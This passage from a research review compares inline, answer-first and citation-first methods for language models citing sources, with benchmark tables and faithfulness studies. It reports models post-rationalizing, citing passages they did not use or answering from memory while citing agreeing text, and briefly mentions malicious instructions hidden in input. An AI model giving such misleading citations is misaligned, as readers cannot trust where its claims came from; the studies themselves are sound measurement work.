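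An appendix to the paper helps show how much of the gap comes from writing without sources. The researchers trained a small question-answering model, Fusion-in-Decoder, that reads five passages and writes an answer without citations, then ran the same search on its answers. Citation recall was 58.1 on ASQA and 39.3 on ELI5, which on both datasets closes about two-thirds of the gap between answers written from memory and answers with inline citations. This estimate is rough, because the small model was trained on ASQA and its answers were much less correct than ChatGPT's. Still, most of the gap probably came from writing without the passages.

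The quality of inline citation also depended heavily on the model. LLaMA 13B, which was not trained to follow instructions, had a citation recall of 10.6 on ASQA, compared with 51.1 for Vicuna 13B, a version of the same model with that training. The original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none.

Sampling four inline answers per question and keeping the one with the best citation recall raised ChatGPT's recall on ASQA from 73.6 to 84.8. Part of that gain is an artifact, because the same score was used to select and grade the answers. On a sample that people also rated, recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9 according to the classifier, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 according to the raters.

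### Drafts written with the document in view

*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) made a fairer comparison by using single documents short enough to fit in the prompt, so the answer-first system could read the whole document before drafting. Its six tasks include answering questions about scientific papers, checking claims and summarizing government reports.

They tested three main approaches. The inline system wrote and cited in one step. The answer-first system wrote an answer, and a retriever then used the task instruction and the answer to find matching passages in the document. In the third approach, a retriever picked the passages first and the model received only those. This is a crude form of citation-first generation in which a search program, rather than the language model, selects the passages.

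The table shows the average evidence quality over the six tasks. Quality is measured on three tasks as the share of statements the evidence supports, and on the other three as how well the evidence matches evidence that people had marked.

| Model | Inline | Answer-first | Retriever selects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 68.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
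| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 46.2 | 44.5 |
| Longchat 7B | 10.5 | 40.5 | 36.3 |

Inline citation was best for the first three models and worst for the other two. Model size doesn't explain this, since Flan-T5-XL has only about 3 billion parameters. Flan-T5-XL was trained on the tasks, while Mistral and Longchat were prompted. The order had little effect on the answers themselves. For the first three models, average answer quality was at most half a point lower with inline citation than with answer-first citation.

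The averages probably understate how well answer-first citation can work. On three of the six tasks, the whole answer is a single label, such as "supported", which gives the retriever very little text to search with. The retriever also returned two passages on most tasks, however many were relevant. If only one is relevant, precision can't exceed 50%, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall can't exceed 67%. On one task with an average of 1.1 relevant passages, answer-first citation scored between 20 and 24 for every model, while GPT-4 scored 64 with inline citation.

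On summaries of government reports, the task with the longest answers, however, answer-first citation scored higher on support for all five models. The difference was only 63 to 62 for GPT-4, which was tested on 100 reports, but 90 to 71 for Flan-T5-XL. Buchmann and colleagues attribute the result to the overlap in wording between a summary and its source, which makes the source easy to find.

Selecting paragraphs before answering gave the best support on questions about scientific papers for four of the five models. With GPT-4, the selected paragraphs supported 83% of answers, compared with 76% for inline citation and 68% for answer-first citation. But the answers themselves scored only 56, compared with 68 for inline citation. GPT-4 also became worse at recognizing which questions the paper couldn't answer. The support score leaves out questions the model declined, so a system can raise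 it by declining the hard ones. As in Mody's experiment, a narrow selection produced well-supported answers that were correct less often.

### Four datasets and two groups of methods

Saxena and colleagues compared more methods. They ran almost all of them on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and sorted them into "generation-time" and "post-hoc" groups. Each group includes one method that uses prompting alone and one that adds retrieval. The generation-time group also includes the fine-tuned LongCite model and CoT Citation, which combines retrieval with written-out reasoning. The post-hoc group also includes CiteBART, a small model trained to predict citations, and CEG, which searches repeatedly and verifies the citations it attaches.

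Each dataset suited one of the groups, so the researchers adapted all four:

- ALCE and LongBench-Cite, a set of questions on long documents, expect answers with inline citations. For the post-hoc methods, a model first wrote a draft without citations.
- REASONS contains scientific sentences that need a citation. The generation-time methods got a list of candidate titles and rewrote each sentence with a citation in it.
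- FEVER contains short factual claims. The generation-time methods wrote out the claim with a citation, and the post-hoc methods attached one to the existing claim.

The post-hoc methods didn't write a draft on REASONS or FEVER. Those results compare ways of finding a source for a given sentence, so they can't show how drafting first affects an answer.

The next table shows the versions with retrieval and the most elaborate method in each group. Times are in seconds, and all other figures are percentages. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall.

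| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | Correctness | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Generation-time, retrieval | 42.2 | 25.7 | 31.9 | 34.0 | 6.5 |
| ALCE | Post-hoc, retrieval | 44.1 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62.0 | 9.1 |
| ALCE | CoT Citation (generation-time) | 23.9 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 37.2 | 17.2 |
| ALCE | CEG (post-hoc) | 62.6 | 31.8 | 42.2 | 74.8 | 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | Generation-time, retrieval | 16.3 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 57.7 | 5.5 |
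| LongBench-Cite | Post-hoc, retrieval | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 78.0 | 5.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | CoT Citation (generation-time) | 15.5 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 65.2 | 17.5 |
| LongBench-Cite | CEG (post-hoc) | 43.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 78.2 | 9.7 |
| REASONS | Generation-time, retrieval | 26.8 | 29.8 | 28.2 | 80.2 | 4.1 |
| REASONS | Post-hoc, retrieval | 26.9 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 81.4 | 10.1 |
| REASONS | CoT Citation (generation-time) | 24.4 | 30.6 | 27.2 | 97.0 | 9.6 |
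| REASONS | CEG (post-hoc) | 24.1 | 28.0 | 25.9 | 98.9 | 6.6 |
| FEVER | Generation-time, retrieval | 78.1 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| FEVER | Post-hoc, retrieval | 71.7 | 63.0 | 67.1 | 75.4 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | CoT Citation (generation-time) | 100.0 | 88.1 | 93.7 | 27.2 | 3.4 |
| FEVER | CEG (post-hoc) | 82.7 | 71.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 2.4 |

Saxena and colleagues' main findings come from comparing CEG, a post-hoc method, with CoT Citation, a generation-time method. On ALCE, CEG had 75% coverage and CoT Citation had 37%. On FEVER, CoT Citation had higher correctness, at 94% against 75% (76.6% in the paper's table), but lower coverage, at 27% against 74%. They conclude that post-hoc methods cover more and generation-time methods are more precise. They recommend starting with post-hoc citation in high-stakes work and using generation-time citation for tasks such as strict claim checking.

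The recommendation doesn't extend to citation-first generation. Saxena and colleagues list FRONT and ReClaim in the generation-time group but test neither.

### What "coverage" counts

The finding that post-hoc methods cover more depends on what coverage means. By the paper's definition, the share of correct citations present in the response, it looks the same as recall. If it were, the FEVER result for CoT Citation would be impossible. With precision p and recall r, correctness is

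F = 2pr / (p + r).

Even with perfect precision, the reported correctness of 0.937 requires a recall of 0.937 / (2 − 0.937), or 0.881. If recall were 0.272, the coverage figure, correctness could be at most 2 × 0.272 / 1.272, or 0.43.

The appendix lists the same recall, 0.881, in a separate column from the coverage of 0.272, so the two measures are different and the stated definition of coverage must be incomplete. A chart calls coverage "entailed coverage", which suggests a check on whether sources support the text, but the paper doesn't explain the term. Perhaps CoT Citation gave a supported citation for only 27% of the claims and recall excluded the rest.

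That reading is a guess, but the REASONS results rule out the stated definition too. With prompting alone, the generation-time method had 2.0% recall and 95.4% coverage, and the post-hoc method had 3.2% recall and 94.6% coverage. A system can evidently score about 95% on coverage while finding almost none of the correct sources.

Saxena and colleagues infer from the ALCE coverage figures that post-hoc methods cite about twice as many relevant sources. Recall is a better measure of this, and on ALCE it partly supports their inference, at 31.8% for CEG and 18.0% for CoT Citation. But CoT Citation, which they recommend for precision, has higher recall on the other three datasets, including FEVER, even though CEG has higher coverage on all three.

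### Retrieval against order

CEG and CoT Citation also differ in how they search, reason and verify, so the gap between their scores doesn't show the effect of order alone. The two versions with plain retrieval give a closer comparison because they use the same kind of retriever and reranker (a model that re-sorts the search results). Here, post-hoc citation was 2.1 points ahead in correctness on ALCE, while generation-time citation was ahead by 7.4 points on LongBench-Cite, 1.0 on REASONS and 9.8 on FEVER. Recall followed the same pattern. Generation-time citation did slightly better overall on these standard measures.

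Retrieval usually made a bigger difference. Adding it to the prompting-only version raised correctness by between 5 and 50 points in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was for generation-time citation on FEVER, from 27.2% to 76.9%.

The exception contradicts the paper's statement that retrieval helps consistently. On ALCE, post-hoc citation with prompting alone scored 88.1% for correctness with perfect precision, more than twice the score of any other method on that dataset. Adding retrieval cut this to 34.0%. Saxena and colleagues don't discuss the result. Their sample prompt for this baseline tells the model to include citation markers in its answer, and the sample answer cites the address of a Wikipedia page. This is closer to inline citation from memory than to adding citations in a second pass, so the score is poor evidence for either order.

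Matching retrieval also changes the comparison of delays. With plain retrieval, generation-time citation averaged 4.8 seconds per question over the four datasets, compared with 7.0 for post-hoc citation. It was faster on every dataset except FEVER, where it was 0.2 seconds slower. LongCite took between 3 and 4 seconds on the two datasets where it ran. A single pass is usually quicker unless the method adds a lot of reasoning. Saxena and colleagues describe generation-time citation as slower, which is true of CoT Citation, at about 17 seconds per question on ALCE and LongBench-Cite.

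Two library experts also rated 100 outputs for each method on each dataset. They counted an output as correct if the cited evidence supported every claim, which was true of 78% of post-hoc outputs and 69% of generation-time outputs. They found fabricated or unlisted sources in 37% of post-hoc outputs and 41% of generation-time outputs. The two post-hoc figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of post-hoc outputs were counted as correct despite citing a source that was invented or outside the reference collection. This can happen if a real source outside the collection supports the claim.

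With more than 1,000 outputs in each group, chance is unlikely to explain a nine-point difference. But the paper reports only averages over all methods and datasets, and the mix of methods and datasets differs between the groups. LongCite ran on two datasets and CiteBART on one. The post-hoc average also includes REASONS and FEVER, where the system kept a sentence that a person had written. The post-hoc systems were rated higher as a group, but we can't tell from these ratings whether citing later was the reason.

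### Quotes that are exact, and quotes that match the claim

A citation can name the right document and still point to the wrong line. Yeginbergen and colleagues scored these separately when they tested FullCite, a framework from June 2026 in which a model follows each claim with a document's label and a word-for-word quote. They compared three versions:

- In the prompt-based version, the model only has instructions to quote exactly.
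- In the constrained version, a finite-state automaton (a program that moves between a few fixed states) keeps track of whether the model is writing a claim, a label or a quote. In each state, it allows only tokens that fit, so a quote has to follow the document's text. If the output breaks the format, the model starts again, up to three times, with more random sampling.
- In the version they call "posthoc", the model writes freely, and software then replaces any inexact quote with the most similar text in the cited document.

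In the third version, the model chooses its citations while writing, so this isn't answer-first generation. The software repairs a quote if its similarity to the original meets a threshold of 0.7. Similarity is the number of words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a model misquotes passage A about the Tarn Bridge as "opened for traffic in May 1931", the two versions share five of seven distinct words, which gives 0.71, and the software changes "for" back to "to".

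The same rule can hide an error. A model might write that the bridge opened in June and quote "opened to traffic in June 1931". The quote also scores 0.71, so the software changes June to May in the quote but leaves June in the claim. The quote now matches the source, but it contradicts the sentence it is supposed to support.

In the answer-first baseline, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered the question, and a search then matched each sentence of the answer to sentences in the documents. The table compares this baseline with the three versions of FullCite, which also use Gemma. The document and span scores are harmonic means of precision and recall against known evidence. "Similarity" is how close a claim and its quote are in meaning, as measured by a small embedding model.

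| Dataset | Method | Document | Span | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Prompt-based | 18.2 | 12.4 | 63.6 |
| ASQA | Constrained | 39.4 | 30.0 | 72.2 |
| ASQA | Repaired quotes | 53.2 | 41.8 | 73.5 |
| ASQA | Answer-first | 93.7 | 75.1 | 42.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Prompt-based | 36.6 | 28.8 | 69.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Constrained | 38.9 | 20.8 | 76.1 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Repaired quotes | 43.4 | 20.9 | 71.9 |
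| BioASQ (biomedical) | Answer-first | 47.4 | 16.8 | 57.3 |
| ExpertQA | Prompt-based | 42.2 | 16.0 | 69.2 |
| ExpertQA | Constrained | 56.1 | 27.3 | 68.0 |
| ExpertQA | Repaired quotes | 44.2 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| ExpertQA | Answer-first | 82.5 | 32.7 | 42.4 |

The answer-first baseline found the right documents most often on all three datasets and the right spans on two. The small number of documents to search favored this baseline. Each question came with an average of 1.6 documents in ASQA, 3.3 in ExpertQA and 5 in BioASQ, so a search that cites something for every sentence will soon cite most of them. The inline versions often cited too little. On BioASQ, 82% of their citations went to the first two of the five documents.

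The known spans are also less certain on the two datasets where the baseline did best, because GPT-5.4-mini extracted them. Only BioASQ came with marked spans. The researchers tested the extraction method on BioASQ, where its spans closely matched the marked ones, and reviewed the results by hand. They also dropped about 850 questions whose documents contained no explicit evidence.

With Qwen3 8B, the other model in the test, repairing the quotes raised span accuracy on ASQA from 12.8 to 61.9 but lowered similarity from 56.6 to 52.2. Span accuracy also rose and similarity fell on the other two datasets.

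The most likely reason is that an inline model writes the claim and the quote together. If it gets a fact wrong, it can put the same mistake in both, and they will match closely. Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that writing them together probably inflates similarity whether or not the source supports the claim. Replacing an invented quote with real text removes that false agreement. Real sentences also contain details that the claim leaves out, which lowers similarity even when the source supports the claim well.

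Low similarity can still indicate a problem in the answer-first baseline. Its search returns the closest sentence even if nothing in the documents supports the claim. It is also unclear from the description whether Gemma was given the documents before answering. If it wasn't, some of its claims may have had no close match in them, as in ALCE.

Forcing quotes to be exact had another drawback. On ASQA, about 40% of the attempts with enforced structure failed even after the retries, and the system replied, without a citation, that it couldn't answer from the documents.

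### Right answers with missing citations

A correct answer can still lack a citation that a reader needs. Buchmann and Gurevych gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each and measured how many of the necessary documents the models cited inline. Their benchmark scores citations only for correct answers.

When one document was enough, models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. They did worse on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need facts from two to four documents. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, cited 87% of the necessary documents when it answered correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B cited 54%. By the paper's counts, about three in ten of GPT-5.2's correct answers were missing a citation to at least one necessary document.

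Models mostly cited the document that contained the final answer and left out those that led to it. With the Tarn Bridge passages, for example, a user might ask when the bridge that Ada Kessler designed opened. A model that answers "May 1931" and cites only passage A, which gives the date, omits passage B, which shows that this is Kessler's bridge. When its citations were incomplete, GPT-5.2 gave one too few on average, and 89% of those it gave were right. On questions that needed only one document, failures were mostly wrong citations.

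Buchmann and Gurevych reduced these omissions by combining the model's own citations with other signals. The first was a search that used the question and the finished answer. The second was attention, the set of weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the scores that different methods give a document, the combined score is

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + b,

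where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system then cites the k documents with the highest scores. The table shows the share of necessary documents cited on MuSiQue, again for correct answers only.

| Model | Inline | Search after the answer | Inline and search | Inline, search and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
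| Qwen3 8B | 68.0 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.1 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 85.4 |

The first two columns show the same pattern as in 2024, now with newer models. Searching for sources after writing the answer works better than inline citation for models that cite poorly, but not for Qwen3 32B. Llama 3.3 70B cites worse than Qwen3 8B, so a larger model isn't always better at citing. Combining the two orders works better than either alone for all four models.

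Part of the gain comes from the test setup. The researchers set k, the number of citations, to one more than the number of necessary documents, so the combined system always gives enough citations, while a model citing inline can stop too soon. A real system wouldn't know how many documents are necessary. The recall score also doesn't penalize unnecessary citations, so an answer that needs two documents can get three without losing points. On questions about scientific papers, where every method could cite only two passages, the full combination raised the share of supported answers from 46.3% to 65.1% for Llama 3.1 8B but made no difference for Qwen3 32B.

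### Adding and removing citations

Adding citations tends to raise recall and lower precision, and removing doubtful ones tends to do the opposite. A second pass can shift a system toward either recall or precision. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured the effect of a second pass that removes or replaces weak citations.

The system in the study uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop to write research briefs with citations. Each of the 63 tasks comes from a published paper, and the correct sources are the works that the paper's authors cited, about 18 on average. This is a strict standard, because another paper could support a claim just as well. Chaganti divides citation recall into two factors:

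citation recall = retrieval recall × utilization.

Retrieval recall is the share of correct sources that the search finds, and utilization is the share of those that the brief cites. If there are ten correct sources, the search finds five and the brief cites four of those, the brief's overall recall is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Changing the order of citing and writing can affect only utilization, unless the system searches again after it has a draft, as RARR does.

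In the experiment, recall stayed near 0.40 when the model had to use its own search results. It rose to about 0.60 when the researcher supplied all the correct papers, but the model still left about two in five of them uncited.

Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 improved support without changing recall. A classifier found support for 58% of cited claims in the search-based briefs, up from 45%. That gain is larger than any difference in correctness that Saxena and colleagues found between the two orders with plain retrieval, although the measures differ.

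Chaganti then tried three ways of repairing shorter briefs after the model had written them: dropping unsupported claims, rewriting weak ones and reattaching their citations. All three raised the share of supported claims by about the same amount but lowered citation recall. The product of support and recall stayed near 0.19, the same as without repair.

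## Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support a statement without having had any effect on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define citation faithfulness to capture this difference. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- a is one of the documents the system retrieved and gave to the model.
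- a supports s.
- a had a causal effect on s.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document says that it is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best night-life. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model could probably have answered without the documents, so it may have answered from memory and then found a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. A reader would see the same answer and citation in both cases. A model that only searches for the word "Berlin" might also cite the night-life document, but checking whether the cited document supports the answer would catch that error.

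The definition implies two tests of whether a citation is faithful. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the statement or how the model arrives at it. Adding irrelevant text should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

### The argument that late citations are unfaithful by design

Wallat and colleagues argue that answer-first citations are unfaithful by design. Their argument has roughly these steps:

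1. Attributing a statement to a source means naming the source as its cause.
2. A citation is therefore faithful only if the source affected the statement.
3. In answer-first generation, the statement is complete before the citing step chooses a source.
4. The citing step therefore doesn't reflect how the model produced the statement, and its citations are unfaithful.

The argument's first step relies on a dictionary definition of "attribute". The AIS standard requires only that the source support the statement, so someone who uses "attribute" in that sense can reject the argument's first step.

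If we accept the causal definition, the argument holds for drafts written from memory, because a document found by a later search wasn't in the model's input when it wrote the draft. The model might have learned the fact from the same page in training, but the definition counts only retrieved documents.

The argument is weaker when the model drafts with the passages in view. A later search may find the passage that the model used, and this citation would meet all three conditions, because the definition concerns the link between a statement and a document, regardless of when the system chose the citation. So step 4 shows only that a search by similarity or entailment uses no information about influence, and that any faithful citations it produces are faithful by coincidence.

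Systems that revise their drafts are another exception. When RARR finds a snippet about the Tarn Bridge and changes the year in the draft from 1932 to 1931, the snippet caused the change.

The timing problem also affects ordinary inline citation, where each marker follows the words it covers. Wallat and colleagues accept that such citations may be faithful but note that this is not guaranteed, so they tested an inline system.

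### Planting words to attract a citation

The system was Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations. For each question, the model predicts which of five passages are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

Wallat and colleagues took short cited phrases from a model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each one to a different document, and asked the question again. A document shouldn't be cited merely because it contains the phrase, so they treated these citations as signs of post-rationalization. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

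Among tests where the model repeated the original statement, planted words attracted a citation in 57%. The paper's abstract presents this figure as a share of citations that lack faithfulness, but it doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

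They also added a control that the original study lacked. A model might cite an altered document for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they subtracted the rate without those words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

In their main test, they planted four words in a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for the claim. The control rate in that test is necessarily zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model gives its original answer. With random passages, the control rate was 0.2%.

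The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the model cited it in 100% of cases without the planted words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them, so the high rate alone is not evidence of severe post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim in question, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations of the same statement, so their 55% may not have this problem, but they had no control to confirm it.

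The table shows the attributable rates in the main test, as percentages. The last three models are search agents that other researchers trained from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
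| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training for correct answers didn't noticeably improve citation. The only statistically clear difference from the base model was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they were trained to search.

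*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a more accurate model is more faithful to its sources. It examines on-policy distillation, in which a model produces outputs and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them. This training raised accuracy on questions about scientific papers. But it also reduced how often the model correctly declined to answer when the researchers deleted the necessary evidence, from 22.0% to 14.4%.

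### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both planting studies used Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Their results are close for random documents (12% and 10.8%) but far apart for documents that were relevant and uncited (57% and 14.0%).

Part of the gap comes from which tests the studies counted. Wallat and colleagues left out tests in which the original statement didn't come back, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every test. The statement came back in 63% to 70% of cases. Even if none of the excluded tests produced a citation of the altered document, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40% of all tests, which is still well above 14%.

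The citation format probably matters too. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could cite the altered document alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the one to the original. The two studies also used different models, planted phrases and ways of choosing documents, and neither varied these one at a time.

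The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might be following instructions when it cites that passage. The planted words might even have influenced the new answer.

Neither study measured whether the original statement depended on its source. The planting test would give the same result whether the model learned about Heath Ledger from the article or from its training. The 14% therefore measures how easily matching words attract a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

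### How Llama decides to add a citation

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to see what triggers a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with a single document. The document either contained the answer or was an unrelated sentence of the same form. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the answer, the model had to choose between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop.

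They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. If D is the bracket's raw score minus the full stop's, the effect of a patch is

(D_patched − D_unrelated) / (D_relevant − D_unrelated).

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the citing behavior seen with the relevant document, and 0 means it had no effect.

Many parts of the network contributed to the citing behavior. An early layer processes the name "Uganda" in the document, and the model then links it to the same name in the question. Copying the internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break citing, even though the question's text is identical in both runs. The state where the model produces the answer was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names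 and may run in parallel with answering.

They could also change the citations while barely changing the answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on correctness. Weakening a stricter selection of components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. In a harder test with several documents per question, strengthening the relevant components raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

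The study supports the idea that models cite by shallow matching and fits the result with Heath Ledger's name. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much answering and citing overlap. They studied one small model, and their design makes name matching easy to find because the unrelated documents are about other subjects. Testing the model with a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would show whether a shared name is enough for the model to cite it.

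### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether the passages influenced the answer. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model used the passages if it now gives the false value, and answered from memory if it repeats the original.

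Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the rate mostly rose with size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, at 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when they moved a date by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved it by 120 to 200. Models seem to rely less on the passages when the date is implausible. In about a quarter of its cases, this model gave the false date but also stated the true one and objected to the source. Abbas and colleagues treated these answers as coming from the passages, although the model had clearly used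 its own knowledge too.

Most real questions also lack this conflict between memory and source. A model that follows an altered passage may still answer from memory when the two agree, so the test could miss many cases of post-rationalization.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers couldn't distinguish claims made from memory from those based on the passages. They say this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary post-rationalization but not this experiment, where the altered passages contradicted the claims made from memory. For one model, the cited passage didn't contain the claimed value in any of 35 cases, so a good classifier should have rejected those claims. The result is better evidence that these classifiers miss wrong dates. When the source does agree with the claim, even a classifier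 that judges support perfectly can't show where the claim came from.

Evidence on stronger models is limited. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from prior knowledge when the retrieved text was noisy. It bases this on low faithfulness scores, which are weaker evidence than changing the source and checking whether the answer changes.

### Whether choosing the quote first solves the problem

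In citation-first generation, the quote can influence the sentence because it is already in the model's input when the model writes. This order seems to avoid post-rationalization, but it doesn't prove that the quote influenced the sentence, because the model might have written the same sentence after a different quote. The model can still draw on the surrounding passages or on memory, as FRONT's mismatched answers and Attribute First's partly supported sentences suggest.

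A model can also choose quotes to suit an answer it already has. Suppose one passage gives 1931 as the year the Tarn Bridge opened, another gives 1932, and the model learned 1932 in training. It may select the second passage and write its sentence from that quote. The citation can then count as faithful because the quote affected the sentence, but the model's training determined which source the reader sees.

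Choosing whole documents in advance also doesn't rule out post-rationalization. Command R+ predicted which documents to cite before it wrote, yet words planted in a document could still lead it to cite that document. But it had access to all the documents as it wrote, and it drafted an answer without citations before writing one with citations, so this did not test a system that writes from selected quotes.

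A direct test would be to change or remove the quote after the model selects it but before it writes the sentence. For example, given the quote "opened to traffic in May 1931", the model would normally write that the bridge opened in 1931.

| Change | If the sentence also changes | If it still says 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the quote but keep the passages | The model needed the quote | The model can get the year elsewhere |
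| Change the year to 1934 in the quote only | The model followed the quote | It used the passages or memory |
| Change the year in the quote and all passages | It followed the supplied text | It used memory |

The test is simplest for the version of ReClaim in which the model that writes the claims never sees the passages, because a claim can then come only from the quote or the model's memory. The test is harder for Attribute First, which marks its chosen spans inside the passages, so changing a span also changes the passage.

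This test wouldn't detect biased selection. To detect it, a researcher could first ask the question without documents to get the model's own answer, then supply two conflicting passages and swap which one supports that answer. If the model keeps quoting whichever passage agrees with its earlier answer, its memory is influencing the selection.

No one appears to have published either test on a citation-first system. The closest design is in *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which has a model write a rubric or checklist before making a decision, then edits that text and checks whether the decision changes as it should. It uses tasks in which a fixed rule determines the right decision after every edit. Quotes have no such rule, but changing a date in a quote would give an equally clear result.

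For now, the case that citation-first generation is more faithful rests mainly on its design.

### Measuring influence after the answer

Supporters of answer-first generation can reply that a system can write its answer without citations, then test which parts of its input changed the output and cite those.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by removing sentences from the input. They write a removal as a vector v, in which v_i is 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes. Let f(v) be the probability that the model would produce the original statement from what remains. ContextCite proceeds as follows:

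1. It draws 32 random versions of the input, each keeping about half the sentences.
2. It runs the model on each version to calculate f(v).
3. It fits the linear formula log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, using a method that sets most of the weights to zero.

The weight w_i is the estimated influence of sentence i. If the Tarn Bridge answer becomes much less likely whenever "The Tarn Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931" is missing, that sentence gets a high weight. Thirty-two runs are often enough even for about 100 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of those sentences.

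In tests on two models and three datasets, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest reduced the statement's probability more than removing those chosen by similarity, attention or gradients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the input. When these instructions changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

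Source sentences that strongly influence a statement also tend to support it. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ContextCite on LongBench-Cite with answers by Llama 3.1 8B. ContextCite reached a citation F1 of 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. Llama scored only 19.7 when prompted to cite inline, and the trained LongCite model scored 72.0.

SelfCite uses removal to choose among citations. The model writes a statement and then proposes up to ten sets of sentences to cite. If C is the whole context and E a proposed set, its score is

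log p(statement | E) − log p(statement | C without E).

The score is high when the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. Choosing citations by this score raised the trained model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, and also training the model on those choices raised it to 79.1. The citations still come after the text they cover, so a system that cites late can still select citations for their influence on that text. The F1 scores measure only whether the cited sentences support the statements, so they don't measure how many of the citations were faithful.

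Removal has several weaknesses. ContextCite needs 32 extra runs, although they can run in parallel. If two sentences give the same fact, removing one may change nothing, which the linear formula handles badly. Removal can also miss indirect influence. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence may get no source because the model can work out the age from the first. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method trained to predict the effects of removal from the model's attention weights. The paper reports that AT2 is about as reliable as repeated removal and several times more efficient.

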